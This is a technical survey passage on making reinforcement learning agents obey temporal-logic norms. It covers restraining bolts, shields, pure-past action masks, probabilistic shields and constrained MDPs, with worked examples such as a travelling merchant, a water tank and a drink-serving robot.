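Some duties, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only when the agent has violated another duty. The standard example is Forrester's "gentle murder" (1984): you must not kill, but if you do, you must do so gently. In a milder version, the merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but if it is in one and bandits attack, it must hand over its goods instead of fighting.

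A designer might try to express both duties in one formula that must hold throughout:

□¬danger ∧ □(danger ∧ attack → unload)

If the merchant never enters a dangerous area, the second half of the formula is automatically true. If it does enter one, the first half is false, so the whole formula is false whatever the merchant does next. The formula is therefore equivalent to □¬danger. The second duty has no effect, so a merchant already in danger gets no further penalty for fighting.

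Neufeld and colleagues prove in the 2022 paper that this happens with any such pair of duties. They also consider a more lenient formula, which accepts a violation of the first duty as long as the agent obeys the second. In most cases, this makes the first duty redundant, so the agent may kill any number of times if it does so gently. They accept the lenient formula for some legal norms, where the second duty is to compensate for breaking the first, but not for moral norms.

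Both failures appear on their map. The strict formula keeps the merchant at home because every way out leads through a dangerous area. Under the lenient formula, the merchant's best route goes through both dangerous areas, and the merchant gives up its goods along the way.

A single formula can only be true or false of a trace, but the two duties rank three outcomes. It is best to stay out of danger, worse to enter it and hand over the goods, and worst to enter it and fight. Separate formulas can express this ranking. Neufeld and colleagues' 2024 bolt penalizes being in danger by 5 and refusing to hand over the goods by 120, so a single step in a dangerous area incurs a penalty of 5 if the merchant hands over the goods and 125 if it fights.

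This advantage comes from keeping the formulas separate, not from using penalties. The original bolt also gives each formula its own number, so it could rank the same three outcomes. But it has no reset, so after one step in danger, □¬danger would be false for the rest of the episode and the merchant would have no incentive to avoid the next dangerous area.

### The Travelling Merchant

The merchant comes from a small game that Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2022, adapted from an older resource-gathering task. It crosses a grid from its home to a market on the other side, earning points for extracting wood and ore on the way and for unloading them at the market. In the 2024 version, it also loses points for unloading elsewhere. It may not step straight back to the square it just left. The labels record the type of square, whether bandits are attacking, what the merchant is carrying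 and, from 2024, whether the sun has set.

Without norms, the merchant in the 2024 version learned to take the route with the most resources and fight in the dangerous areas. Neufeld and colleagues then trained it with Q-learning for 5,000 episodes under each of three sets of norms.

The "pacifist" norms are the two duties about danger, with weights of 5 and 120. For this test, Neufeld and colleagues forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, which took it through the first dangerous area. It unloaded its goods there, as the second duty requires, and then avoided the second dangerous area, although the route through it offered more resources. They note that without the reset the merchant would have entered the second area, since the penalty for the first would have continued either way.

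The "environmentally friendly" norms prohibit extracting wood, with a weight of 100, but permit it if the merchant has no wood yet. The merchant extracted wood once, which is the most it could take without a net penalty.

The "early" norm is an achievement obligation to reach the market before sunset after leaving home, with a weight of 50. Its violation formula is

◇(home ∧ (¬market U sundown))

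The merchant learned to take a shorter and less profitable route and arrived in time.

In all three cases the merchant learned what the norms required. The evidence is thin, because it consists of one learned route per case in one small game, and Neufeld and colleagues chose the penalties by trial and error. The results do not depend on those exact penalties, however. In a 2026 paper mainly about Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues searched for the merchant's weights with a different method from their 2025 one. They found different weights, but the merchant learned the same policy.

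The forced movement in the pacifist test matters more. In their 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues report that without it, when the only norm is to avoid danger, the merchant circles near its home until the episode times out. It does this because the only way to the market leads through a dangerous area, and the penalty outweighs what it could earn there. Penalties thus remove the reward for waiting, but the agent may still wait to avoid a penalty.

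### Maximally compliant policies

Neither the 2019 bolt nor the 2024 version comes with a definition of the most obedient behaviour possible. Neufeld and colleagues (2025) supply one by separating the norms from the task and from each other. Each norm i gets its own reward signal, which is −1 whenever the agent violates that norm and 0 otherwise. Let Vᵢ^π(s) be the expected discounted sum of this signal if the agent starts in state s of the product MDP and follows policy π. A policy π* is maximally compliant if

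Vᵢ^π*(s) = max Vᵢ^π(s) over all policies π, for every norm i and every state s

No other policy does better on any norm from any starting point. The definition does not include the task reward, so the merchant that circles near its home satisfies it if the only norm is to avoid danger.

Their first theorem is that a maximally compliant policy minimises the expected discounted count of violations of each norm. This follows because each violation contributes −1, so Vᵢ is the negative of that count, and maximising Vᵢ minimises the count. The theorem depends on the reset, since without it the automaton would add to the count at every step after the first violation.

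Discounting weakens the result because later violations count for less, so an agent that cannot avoid a violation has a reason to postpone it. A violation at step t counts as γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, one violation at step 0 counts as 1, while three at step 11 count as 3 × 0.9¹¹, or about 0.94. If those are the only two options, a maximally compliant policy chooses the three later violations.

A maximally compliant policy does not always exist. For each norm, some actions in a given state are optimal, meaning that they lead to the fewest discounted violations of that norm. The 2025 paper requires these sets of actions to overlap:

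In every state of the product MDP, at least one action is optimal for all norms at once.

If this condition holds, the agent can choose such an action in every state, and the resulting policy is optimal for each norm separately. The converse is also true, because a policy that is optimal for a norm from every state chooses only actions that are optimal for that norm.

The condition fails when norms conflict. Suppose the merchant must reach the market before sunset and must also stay out of danger, but every route to the market crosses a dangerous area. When it has to decide whether to enter, either choice violates one of the norms. No action is optimal for both, so no policy is maximally compliant. Neufeld and colleagues resolve such conflicts with ordered normative restraining bolts, which rank the norms and use penalty weights computed to enforce the ranking.

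Even a ranked set of norms may not cover every situation in which breaking one would be right. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) adds a version that treats norms as expressions of human values and permits a violation whenever those values justify it.

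## Forbidding actions: shields and action masks

A bolt that rewards or penalizes the agent leaves every action available, so the agent will still break the rule whenever doing so earns more reward overall. A shield removes the forbidden actions and leaves the rewards unchanged. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed this method for rules written in temporal logic. They define safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying the rule both during and after training.

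If the waiter cannot hand Anna a second drink, whoever writes the rule does not have to find a reward large enough to deter it, and so does not need to know even the order of magnitude of the task rewards. The ban also works from the first episode, when an agent under a bolt has not yet learned how a violation affects its reward.

However, a shield can enforce only safety rules, meaning rules for which every violation happens at a definite step and cannot be repaired afterward. "No second drink for Anna" is a safety rule, but "Anna gets a drink at some point" is not, because a robot that stands still all evening never takes an action that breaks it. Adding a deadline, such as a drink within ten steps, makes the second rule a safety rule too. The shield would then have to stop the robot from waiting once it had just enough time left to fetch the drink.

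### Computing a shield

The running example of Alshiekh and colleagues is a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second and a closed one lets in nothing, while 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. Every second, the agent sets the valve to open or closed. Its task is to save energy, and it has to discover how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and to limit wear, each new valve setting must last at least three seconds:

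□(level > 0) ∧ □(level < 100) ∧ □((open ∧ ○close) → ○○close ∧ ○○○close) ∧ □((close ∧ ○open) → ○○open ∧ ○○○open)

The shield comes from this rule in five steps.

1. **Safety automaton.** Software turns the rule into an automaton that reads one observation l and one action a per second. For the tank, it has to remember the valve's setting and whether that setting has lasted one, two or at least three seconds. Any breach leads to an error state.
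2. **Abstract model of the world.** The designer supplies a second automaton that describes what can happen, without probabilities. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres a second; with the valve closed, it falls by 0 to 1. The model can leave out the heater, and it can be coarse, but it must allow everything that the real tank can do.
3. **Game.** The two automata run side by side, and each pair of their states is a position in a game between the agent and its environment. In each round, the environment picks an observation and the agent answers with an action. The agent loses if the safety automaton reaches its error state while the environment has kept to the model. The tank's game has 602 positions.
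4. **Winning region.** This is the largest set W of positions in which the agent can stay forever. For every position g in W and every observation l, some action a must lead back into W, so that δ(g, l, a) ∈ W, where δ gives the next position. An algorithm finds W by elimination. It starts with all positions that are not yet lost and keeps deleting those from which the environment can force the agent out of the remaining set.
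5. **Permitted actions.** In position g, after observation l, the shield permits exactly the actions a for which δ(g, l, a) ∈ W.

The fourth step lets the shield plan ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues compare it to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. For the tank, the result is that the valve must not open when the level is above 93 litres or close when it is below 4. Both limits follow from the worst case over three seconds, counting in whole litres:

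| Seconds after the switch | Opened at 93 | Opened at 94 | Closed at 4 | Closed at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 96 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 97 | 98 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 99 | 100 | 1 | 0 |

If the valve opens at 93 litres, it can close again at 99, after which the level cannot rise. If it opens at 94, the tank may fill to 100, which breaks the rule. If the valve closes at 4 litres, it can reopen at 1, and the level then stops falling because an open valve lets in at least 1 litre a second. If it closes at 3, the tank may run dry.

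The elimination finds the upper limit by working backwards. It first removes the position with 98 litres and the valve open for two seconds, because the agent must keep the valve open for a third second and may overflow the tank. It then removes the position with 96 litres and the valve open for one second, because that position can lead to the first. The shield forbids opening the valve at 94 litres, since doing so can lead to the position at 96. The position with 94 litres and a closed valve stays in the winning region, because the agent can leave the valve closed.

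Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the world stays within the model, the agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one permitted action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some world consistent with the model and the history so far, a later breach would be possible whatever the agent did next. The real tank might not overflow from 94 litres, since the flow is often below its maximum, but the shield guards against every possible overflow, however unlikely.

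### Before or after the agent's choice

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice. The agent in effect learns in a product MDP with the unsafe actions removed. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent chooses and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Unlike a restraining bolt, a post-posed shield also works on an agent that has finished learning.

When a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the designer has to choose what reward the agent records for the action it chose but did not perform. The designer can punish the rejected action, which reintroduces penalties even though the agent never breaks the rule. Alternatively, the agent can credit the rejected action with the reward its replacement earned, but then it has no reason to stop choosing unsafe actions. With either method, the shield has to stay on after training, because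 even punishment does not guarantee that the final policy never chooses unsafe actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. In a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishments found the best path. This supports leaving the rewards unchanged, but the evidence is a single result from a small environment.

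Standard learning algorithms still converge under either kind of shield if the agent also receives the shield's state as input. A post-posed shield must also choose replacement actions consistently, because otherwise the effects of choosing the same action in the same state would change over time.

### One past-looking formula per action

In *Pure-Past Action Masking* (2024), Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues forbid actions without using the game. Their mask has one formula φₐ for each action a, and the agent may take a only when φₐ is true of the history so far. The group, which includes De Giacomo, first presented the method in *Preemptive Restraining Bolts* (2023), a workshop paper named after the original restraining bolt.

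The formulas use two operators that look back. ⊖φ, "yesterday", means that φ held at the previous step. φ S ψ, "since", means that ψ held at some step up to now and φ has held at every step after it. From the second comes an abbreviation, written here as ◆φ, for "φ holds now or held at some earlier step". For a party with several guests, Varricchione and colleagues give a long formula for the action "serve". Its part about Anna's drinks says in effect

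at Anna's table ∧ holding a drink ∧ ¬◆(served Anna a drink) ∧ (¬minor ∨ ¬holding alcohol)

Like the original bolt, the mask can have its own sensors, and nobody has to link its fluents to the robot's features. But the bolt's rule was about an outcome, Anna receiving alcohol, which the bolt could check after the robot acted. The mask has to allow or block an action before the robot takes it, so its author needs to know that serving at Anna's table while holding wine results in Anna receiving alcohol, and has to write the formula to reflect this.

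Checking such a formula does not require the agent to store its history. φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true one step ago. Whether Anna has ever had a drink thus depends only on whether she is getting one now and on the answer from the previous step. Varricchione and colleagues prove that, for every pure-past formula, the current fluents and the previous step's truth values for all subformulas determine the current truth values. The work per step grows with the length of the formula but not with the length of the episode.

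Their optimality theorem uses a product MDP whose states are pairs (s, v), where s is the agent's state and v is the set of subformulas that are currently true. In (s, v), the agent may take only the actions available in s whose formulas are in v. The rewards do not change. According to the theorem, an optimal policy for this MDP is optimal among all policies that obey the mask, including those that use the entire history. The proof is short because v contains everything about the past that affects which actions the mask permits.

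The set v also contains the fluents, since a fluent is the simplest kind of subformula. The agent in the theorem is therefore told whether the guest is a minor, which avoids the doubtful step in the bolt's theorem. An agent that receives only the list of permitted actions obeys the mask just as strictly, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will find the best obedient policy.

A mask with k distinct subformulas adds at most k true-or-false features to the agent's state, so it multiplies the number of states by at most 2ᵏ, or 1,024 for k = 10. A shield can be doubly exponential in the length of its rule, although the 2023 paper gave a single exponential. Masks have the advantage only when a short past-looking formula exists. Alechina (2023) warns in the lecture slides *Pure Past Action Masking* that the formulas needed to match a given shield can be very large.

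For every shield, some mask with the same information permits exactly the same actions. In an automaton built from a temporal formula, each state has a past-looking formula that describes exactly the histories leading to it. The proof uses this known result to write a formula for each action that covers all the situations in which the shield would permit it. But the proof assumes the mask has the state of the shield's abstract model as a fluent, so a mask that copies a shield in this way still needs the model.

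The 2024 paper describes masks as being as expressive as shields, but it proves only that masks can express every constraint that shields can. In slides, Alechina also claims the converse, that shields can express every constraint that masks can. This is plausible because "take this action only if its formula holds" is itself a safety rule.

Masks can also repair a badly designed reward. In a boat race on a small circular track, the agent loses 1 point per step and earns 3 for reaching a checkpoint in the clockwise direction, so it can collect points by moving back and forth over one checkpoint. Varricchione and colleagues let it move west only if the last checkpoint was the southern or eastern one:

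(¬(north ∨ west)) S (south ∨ east)

Similar formulas govern the other directions. With the rewards unchanged, the masked agent learned to complete laps, while the agent without a mask ended up making as many anticlockwise moves as clockwise ones.

### Who does the arithmetic

For the water tank, Varricchione and colleagues give this mask:

φ_open = level ≤ 93 ∧ (close → ⊖close ∧ ⊖⊖close)

φ_close = level ≥ 4 ∧ (open → ⊖open ∧ ⊖⊖open)

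In the mask, the limits 93 and 4 are constants written by a person, whereas the shield's algorithm derived them from the model. Without a shield to copy from, the person writing the mask has to work out the three-second worst case by hand. If they write 94, the agent can overflow the tank without ever taking a forbidden action. The optimality theorem would still hold, because it guarantees only that the agent obeys the mask, even if the mask fails to enforce the intended rule.

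The printed formulas contain another kind of mistake, because they can forbid every action. Suppose the valve opens at 93 litres and the level is 95 a second later. The agent may not choose "open", because the level is above 93, and it may not choose "close", because the valve has been open for only one second. The same happens if the valve closes at 4 litres and the level drops to 3. This violates Varricchione and colleagues' assumption that some action is always available.

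The limits should apply only when the valve changes its setting, with looser ones while it keeps it:

φ_open = (close → level ≤ 93 ∧ ⊖close ∧ ⊖⊖close) ∧ (open → level ≤ 97)

φ_close = (open → level ≥ 4 ∧ ⊖open ∧ ⊖⊖open) ∧ (close → level ≥ 2)

An open valve may stay open for another second at levels up to 97 litres, since the level can then reach at most 99. A closed valve may stay closed down to 2 litres. If the valve opens at 93 litres, the agent can now keep it open at 95 and 97 and close it at 99.

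Shield synthesis rules out such dead ends because every position in the winning region has a permitted action, but it relies on the model being accurate. If a fault raises the inflow to 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the tank to 102. Allowing for this fault in the model lowers the limit to 90 litres, which also restricts the agent when nothing is wrong.

The shield has to work only in worlds that fit the model, so if an observation contradicts the model, the game counts as won for the agent and the shield permits every action from then on. If a tank's level rose by 3 litres in one second, which the model rules out, the tank would therefore lose its protection when protection mattered most, unless the designer had added a separate fallback.

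Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for an approximate model the main drawback of their method, but an unavoidable one. If the safe actions depend on the state of the world, something has to specify which actions are safe in which states.

### When no safe action remains

If the agent has no winning strategy for a rule from the start, no shield exists. For example, if the open valve delivered only half a litre a second while a full litre could flow out, the environment could empty the tank whatever the agent did. The merchant has the same problem when its sunset deadline conflicts with its duty to stay out of danger. A shield cannot enforce both norms, so the designer has to drop or weaken one. With penalties, the designer can keep both and rank them.

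### Allowing a small risk

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield blocks any action that could lead to a breach, however small the probability. If every step on a slippery floor carries a one-in-a-million risk of spilling a drink, a shield enforcing a rule against spills stops a waiter from walking at all. Probabilistic shields instead keep the probability of a breach below a limit.

Actions that are each within a risk limit can exceed it together. Suppose the limit for a whole evening is 8% and the waiter has a 5% chance of a spill each time it hurries. Two hurried trips carry a risk of 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, so a shield needs memory of the first trip to forbid the second. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that an earlier type, the δ-shield, has no such memory. It compares the risk of each action with that of the safest one available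 and guarantees no overall limit.

Even with memory, a shield cannot always be both safe and as permissive as possible. Suppose a robot carrying a glass of wine meets either Anna or Ben, depending on a coin toss. Both are minors, and the probability of serving alcohol to a minor may be at most 50%. A policy of serving Anna but not Ben meets the limit exactly, and so does the reverse, but serving whichever one the robot meets raises the probability to 100%. Whether the robot may serve Anna therefore depends on what it would have done if it had met Ben, which the shield cannot observe. If the shield permits serving both Anna and Ben, it is unsafe, but if it blocks serving either one, it rules out a policy that is within the limit.

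Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, some small MDP has this problem. With a limit of 0, the classical shield has both properties. They therefore settle for safe shields that permit as much as they can without becoming unsafe, such as one that permits wine for Anna but not for Ben. Their online version starts by permitting only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds choices that the agent has tried to make, as long as the total risk stays under the limit.

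In a power-management task with a risk limit of 1%, an agent without a shield had a 47.9% probability of failure. A δ-shield permitted all of the agent's actions, so it did not reduce this risk. The online shield reduced it to 1.0% and permitted 79.0% of the agent's choices, compared with 77.1% for the classical shield. On a large drone-delivery map with a risk limit of 20%, the online shield permitted 73.3% of choices and the classical shield permitted only 16.0%. All of these shields need the full MDP, including its transition probabilities.

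Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem of the unobserved alternative by making the agent commit itself in advance. Each state carries a risk allowance q, which starts at the overall limit. Along with each action, the agent decides what allowance it will have in each possible next state, subject to two conditions:

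- The average of the next allowances, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current allowance.
- No state may receive less than an upper estimate of the smallest risk achievable from it.

Before the coin toss, the robot has an allowance of 50%. It can assign 100% to meeting Anna and 0% to meeting Ben, or the reverse, but not 100% to both. Any policy that depends only on the current state and allowance then keeps the total risk within the limit, both during and after training. The best such policy comes close to the best safe policy overall, and gets closer as the risk estimates improve. The method requires knowing the probabilities that matter for safety.

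### Learning the model as well

In most applications of reinforcement learning, nobody knows these probabilities. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. As the agent explores, their method estimates an interval for each probability and recomputes the shield. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower bound and permits it. The robust shield may block so many actions that the agent never collects the data needed to narrow the intervals, while the optimistic shield lets the agent collect that data but risks violations.

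Their shield looks a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores risks that the agent has already taken, so the agent may reach a state where every action exceeds the limit. The shield then permits the safest action and any others whose risk is within a set margin of that action's risk. The agent can therefore always act, but the limit no longer holds in such a state.

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train a task policy alongside a backup policy that learns only to avoid breaching a safety rule. The rule can be any safety rule that a finite automaton can track. The shield allows the task policy's action if the backup could then take over and keep the risk of a breach below that step's allowance. Otherwise, the backup acts immediately. The allowances add up to at most the overall risk limit, so a 5% limit over 100 steps leaves 0.05% per step.

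The strength of their guarantee depends on what the designer knows. If the transition probabilities are known, the agent is safe from the start of training, provided the backup policy can keep the risk within the limit from every starting state. If the method has to estimate them, the guarantee becomes statistical. A third version learns the risk of each action without a model and guarantees only that its estimates converge.

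Shields can work in continuous worlds if a coarse model is enough. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car whose state was its exact position and heading. The shield needed only data on which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, and the shielded car never crashed.

When nobody can write such a model, the agent has to learn one. Goodall and Belardinelli outline a version for deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks replace tables. This version uses DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a compressed model of its world and simulates possible futures in it. The safety guarantee requires the learned model to be well calibrated, meaning that events it predicts with 1% probability happen about 1% of the time. In their experiments, this version reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

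## Limiting expected violations: automaton costs in constrained MDPs

In a constrained MDP, the designer sets how many violations are acceptable on average, and the agent maximizes its reward within that limit. Rewards and violations are separate quantities, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many deliveries one surplus drink is worth, as they would with penalties. A classical shield, by contrast, allows no violations.

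### Counting violations as costs

A constrained MDP is an MDP with one or more cost functions cᵢ, which assign a number to each move just as the reward function does, and a limit dᵢ for each. If J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and Cᵢ(π) is its expected total for cost i, the agent has to

maximise J(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i

Doubling all the task rewards does not change the best policy, whereas under a fixed penalty it could make a violation worthwhile. Designers often discount both totals, but the worked examples below do not.

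*Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses an automaton to determine the cost. A translation function turns each move into a symbol, such as "drink for Anna" or "no drink for Anna". The automaton reads the symbol and changes state, and the new state determines the cost. For Anna's drinks, the state *Too many* could have a cost of 1 and the other two states a cost of 0.

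To count violations, the designer must add a cost of 1 only when the automaton enters *Too many*, not at every step it spends there. The cost of an evening is then 0 or 1, and its expected value is the probability that Anna gets a second drink. If every surplus drink should count, the designer can reset the automaton after each one, as a normative restraining bolt does. A limit of 0.25 then allows an average of one surplus drink every four evenings.

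As with a restraining bolt, the agent needs the automaton's state as an input. Quint and colleagues feed it to the agent's neural network as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the current state.

### A policy that has to toss a coin

Suppose the merchant has two routes to market. Route A earns 10 but crosses a dangerous area, which counts as one violation. Route B earns 6 and involves no violations. The limit is an average of 0.25 violations per journey.

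If the merchant takes route A with probability p, then on average it earns 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p and commits p violations. The limit requires p ≤ 0.25, so the best policy takes route A a quarter of the time and earns 7 on average. A merchant that always makes the same choice must take route B and earn 6, because always taking route A would result in four times the allowed violations.

No fixed penalty leads to this mixture. With a penalty of λ per violation, route A is worth 10 − λ and route B is worth 6:

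| Penalty λ | Value of A | Value of B | Best policy | Violations per journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 6 | always A | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | any mixture | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | always B | 0 |

At λ = 4, the right mixture is among the best policies, but so is every other policy, including the one that always breaks the rule. No fixed penalty can make the mixture the only best policy, because subtracting penalties from rewards gives an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal policy that does not randomise. A constrained MDP may have no such optimal policy, as *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, citing Altman's 1999 book on the subject.

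But the agent rarely has to randomise much. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomness. With one constraint, the agent therefore needs to choose randomly between two actions in at most one state. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* has a similar result for long-run averages, where M constraints require randomness in at most M states.

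### Letting the penalty adjust itself

For a small MDP with known probabilities, linear programming finds the best mixture directly. Learning agents more often use a Lagrangian method, which turns the constrained problem into a sequence of ordinary ones. For one constraint with limit d, it looks for the solution of

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

The number λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, acts as a penalty weight that changes during training. Training repeats four steps:

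1. The agent acts for a number of episodes with its current policy, while the software records rewards and costs separately.
2. An ordinary learning algorithm improves the policy for the combined reward r − λc.
3. The software estimates the average cost per episode, Ĉ.
4. It updates the multiplier by the rule λ ← max(0, λ + α(Ĉ − d)), where α sets the size of the change.

The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below, but never drops below zero. Each constraint has its own multiplier, so when the agent stays below one limit, the penalty for that constraint falls and the agent can focus more on the other constraints and its task.

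In the two-route example, let λ start at 0 and α be 0.6, and assume the merchant finds the best route for the current penalty in every round. Each round on route A includes one violation, so λ rises by 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Each round on route B includes none, so λ falls by 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The merchant takes route A for nine rounds, until λ reaches 4.05 and route B becomes better. One round on B lowers λ to 3.90, so the merchant returns to A, which raises λ to 4.35. It then takes B three times, until λ is back at 3.90, and the cycle of one A and three Bs repeats.

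Over each cycle, the merchant averages 0.25 violations and earnings of 7, the best possible result, but it never learns the policy that achieves this. After training, it always takes route A if training stopped when λ was 3.90, and always takes route B, earning 6, if training stopped at any other point in the cycle.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) found the same behaviour in a monitoring task in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between its two available actions with equal probability solves the task. With weights on the two requirements, the agent instead shuttles to and from the base or stays in one region forever, unless both weights are exactly 1, which makes all policies equally good.

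If some policy meets every requirement by some margin, an agent whose multipliers keep changing provably meets its requirements in the long run with probability one, and its reward comes close to the best possible. This guarantee covers the agent's behaviour over time, not the policy at any single moment, so it does not apply if someone stops the updates and keeps the latest policy.

The remedy is to give the agent the multiplier as an additional input. During training, the agent learns how to act for many sampled values of the multiplier, and the update rule is used only when the trained agent runs. The multiplier then works as a memory of how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement. With four regions to monitor, all 100 test runs of the trained agent met the requirements. An ordinary Lagrangian learner, which has to relearn its behaviour whenever the penalty changes, reacted slowly.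 In one run of 400,000 rounds, a multiplier passed the critical value near round 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about round 390,000.

A designer can also mix finished policies. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) combines deterministic policies that are all optimal at the same multiplier. For the merchant, this means drawing "always A" with probability 25% or "always B" with probability 75% before each journey.

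### Tests in simulated robots and video games

Quint and colleagues combined automaton costs with a Lagrangian method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal, press buttons or push a box without touching hazards. They trained the agents with PPO, which improves a neural-network policy in small steps, and set a limit of 25 on the expected cost per episode. The automaton's input was the distance to the nearest hazard, divided into ten levels. Only one of the two groups of agents received the automaton's state as an input.

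The following table gives some of the results for the last 25 training episodes, as percentages of what an unconstrained agent earned and of the violations it committed:

| Robot and task | Reward with automaton state | Reward without | Violations with automaton state | Violations without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Push 1 | 54.9 | 69.2 | 4.2 | 49.6 |
| Point, Push 2 | 93.8 | 67.0 | 17.3 | 29.5 |
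| Car, Goal 1 | 82.5 | 80.3 | 29.5 | 47.5 |
| Car, Button 2 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 14.7 | 0.9 |

Quint and colleagues report that the extra input gave a strictly better result in 6 of 12 environments, judged by both reward and the costs accumulated over the whole of training. Accumulated costs fell in 11 environments. Judged by reward and violations at the end of training, the extra input was better on both measures in only 4. In some of the harder tasks, agents with and without the extra input earned almost no reward, so violations may have been few there only because the robot barely did its task.

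The rule in these tests was about touching a hazard, which depends only on the robot's present state. The automaton summarised distance information that the robot's sensors already provided, so the gains are evidence that the summary was useful, not that the agent can learn rules that depend on the past.

Quint and colleagues' tests in Atari games and MuJoCo, a physics simulator, did involve sequences. One rule forbade "dithering", such as moving left, right, left, then right, and another forbade moving in the same direction four times in a row. These tests used fixed penalties and set no limit on violations. In Breakout, the best penalty reduced violations of the same-direction rule from 13.59 to 0.45 per 100 steps, and the average score rose from 272 to 297. In Seaquest, violations of that rule fell from 9.74 to 2.71, but so did the score, from 2,250 to 1,859.

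A simulated running robot, Half Cheetah, illustrates how much depends on the size of the penalty:

| Penalty coefficient | Reward per episode | Dithering violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,459 | 80.6 |
| 1 | 2,055 | 73.1 |
| 10 | 2,524 | 62.3 |
| 100 | 1,495 | 43.3 |
| 1,000 | 639 | 16.7 |

A designer who wanted at most 50 violations would have to find a suitable coefficient by trial and error. A Lagrangian method automates that search, but Quint and colleagues did not try it on this robot.

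Costs that arise only at the moment of violation give the agent little warning, so Quint and colleagues also tested adding cost as the automaton approaches a violating state and subtracting it as the automaton moves away. They estimate from past episodes how many steps usually pass between each automaton state and the next violation, and assign higher costs to states with fewer steps. In Safety Gym, this improved the trade-off only when the penalty was small.

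### Limits on the probability of breaking a formula

If an episode can contain at most one violation, limiting the expected cost also limits the probability of breaking the rule. A designer can similarly handle rules that a shield cannot enforce, such as "Anna gets a drink at some point", by requiring that they be satisfied with at least a given probability.

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, show why the task and the rule should be specified separately. In their example, an agent must reach a target without entering an unsafe state. Action *a* is always safe and reaches the target half the time. Action *b* succeeds more often but leads to the unsafe state 40% of the time. If a single formula demands both safety and success, the best policy always chooses *b*, despite the 40% risk. If the designer instead asks for the highest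 chance of success with at least 90% safety, the best policy chooses *b* a quarter of the time, which lowers the risk to 10%.

Wagner and colleagues study infinite traces, where an agent may need to make its random choice once and keep to it. For example, a merchant may want to keep visiting the market forever but be required, with a probability of at least 90%, to eventually settle down for good. If it tosses a coin every day to decide whether to settle, it will certainly settle eventually and never achieve its own aim. If it instead tosses a weighted coin once, at the start, it can settle with a probability of exactly 90% and otherwise keep visiting the market forever. Wagner and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal mixture of two policies, each of which depends only on the current state of the product MDP.

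In Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, the goal and the constraint are both formulas that a finite stretch of a trace can make permanently true. A small example from that paper requires both memory and randomness. An agent wants to reach a goal, and must visit a checkpoint with a probability of at least 0.9. Episodes start in one of two places with equal probability:

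- In one place, the agent can try for the checkpoint as often as it likes, with a 10% chance of success each time, before it leaves for the goal.
- In the other, it has to choose between the checkpoint and the goal.

In the place that allows repeated attempts, under the best policy, the agent keeps trying until it has visited the checkpoint and then goes to the goal. It needs memory for this because it returns to its starting state after visiting the checkpoint. In the other place, it chooses the checkpoint with probability 0.8. Across both places, it therefore visits the checkpoint with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and reaches the goal with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, the highest the constraint allows.

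Two automata, one for each formula, provide the memory. Xuan and Wang prove that an optimal policy can balance the two formulas until one is true and then concentrate on the other. A linear program finds this policy if the transition probabilities are known. Wagner and colleagues instead estimate the probabilities as the agent explores and solve a linear program for the estimated model. Their method approaches the best permitted policy in the limit, but they point out that no method for this kind of problem can guarantee a good policy after a finite amount of training.

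Other recent work replaces the linear program with deep learning. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) splits a temporal rule into things that must happen, which become subgoals, and things that must never happen, which become constraints. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) runs an automaton for each rule and combines the resulting costs with PPO and a Lagrangian method.

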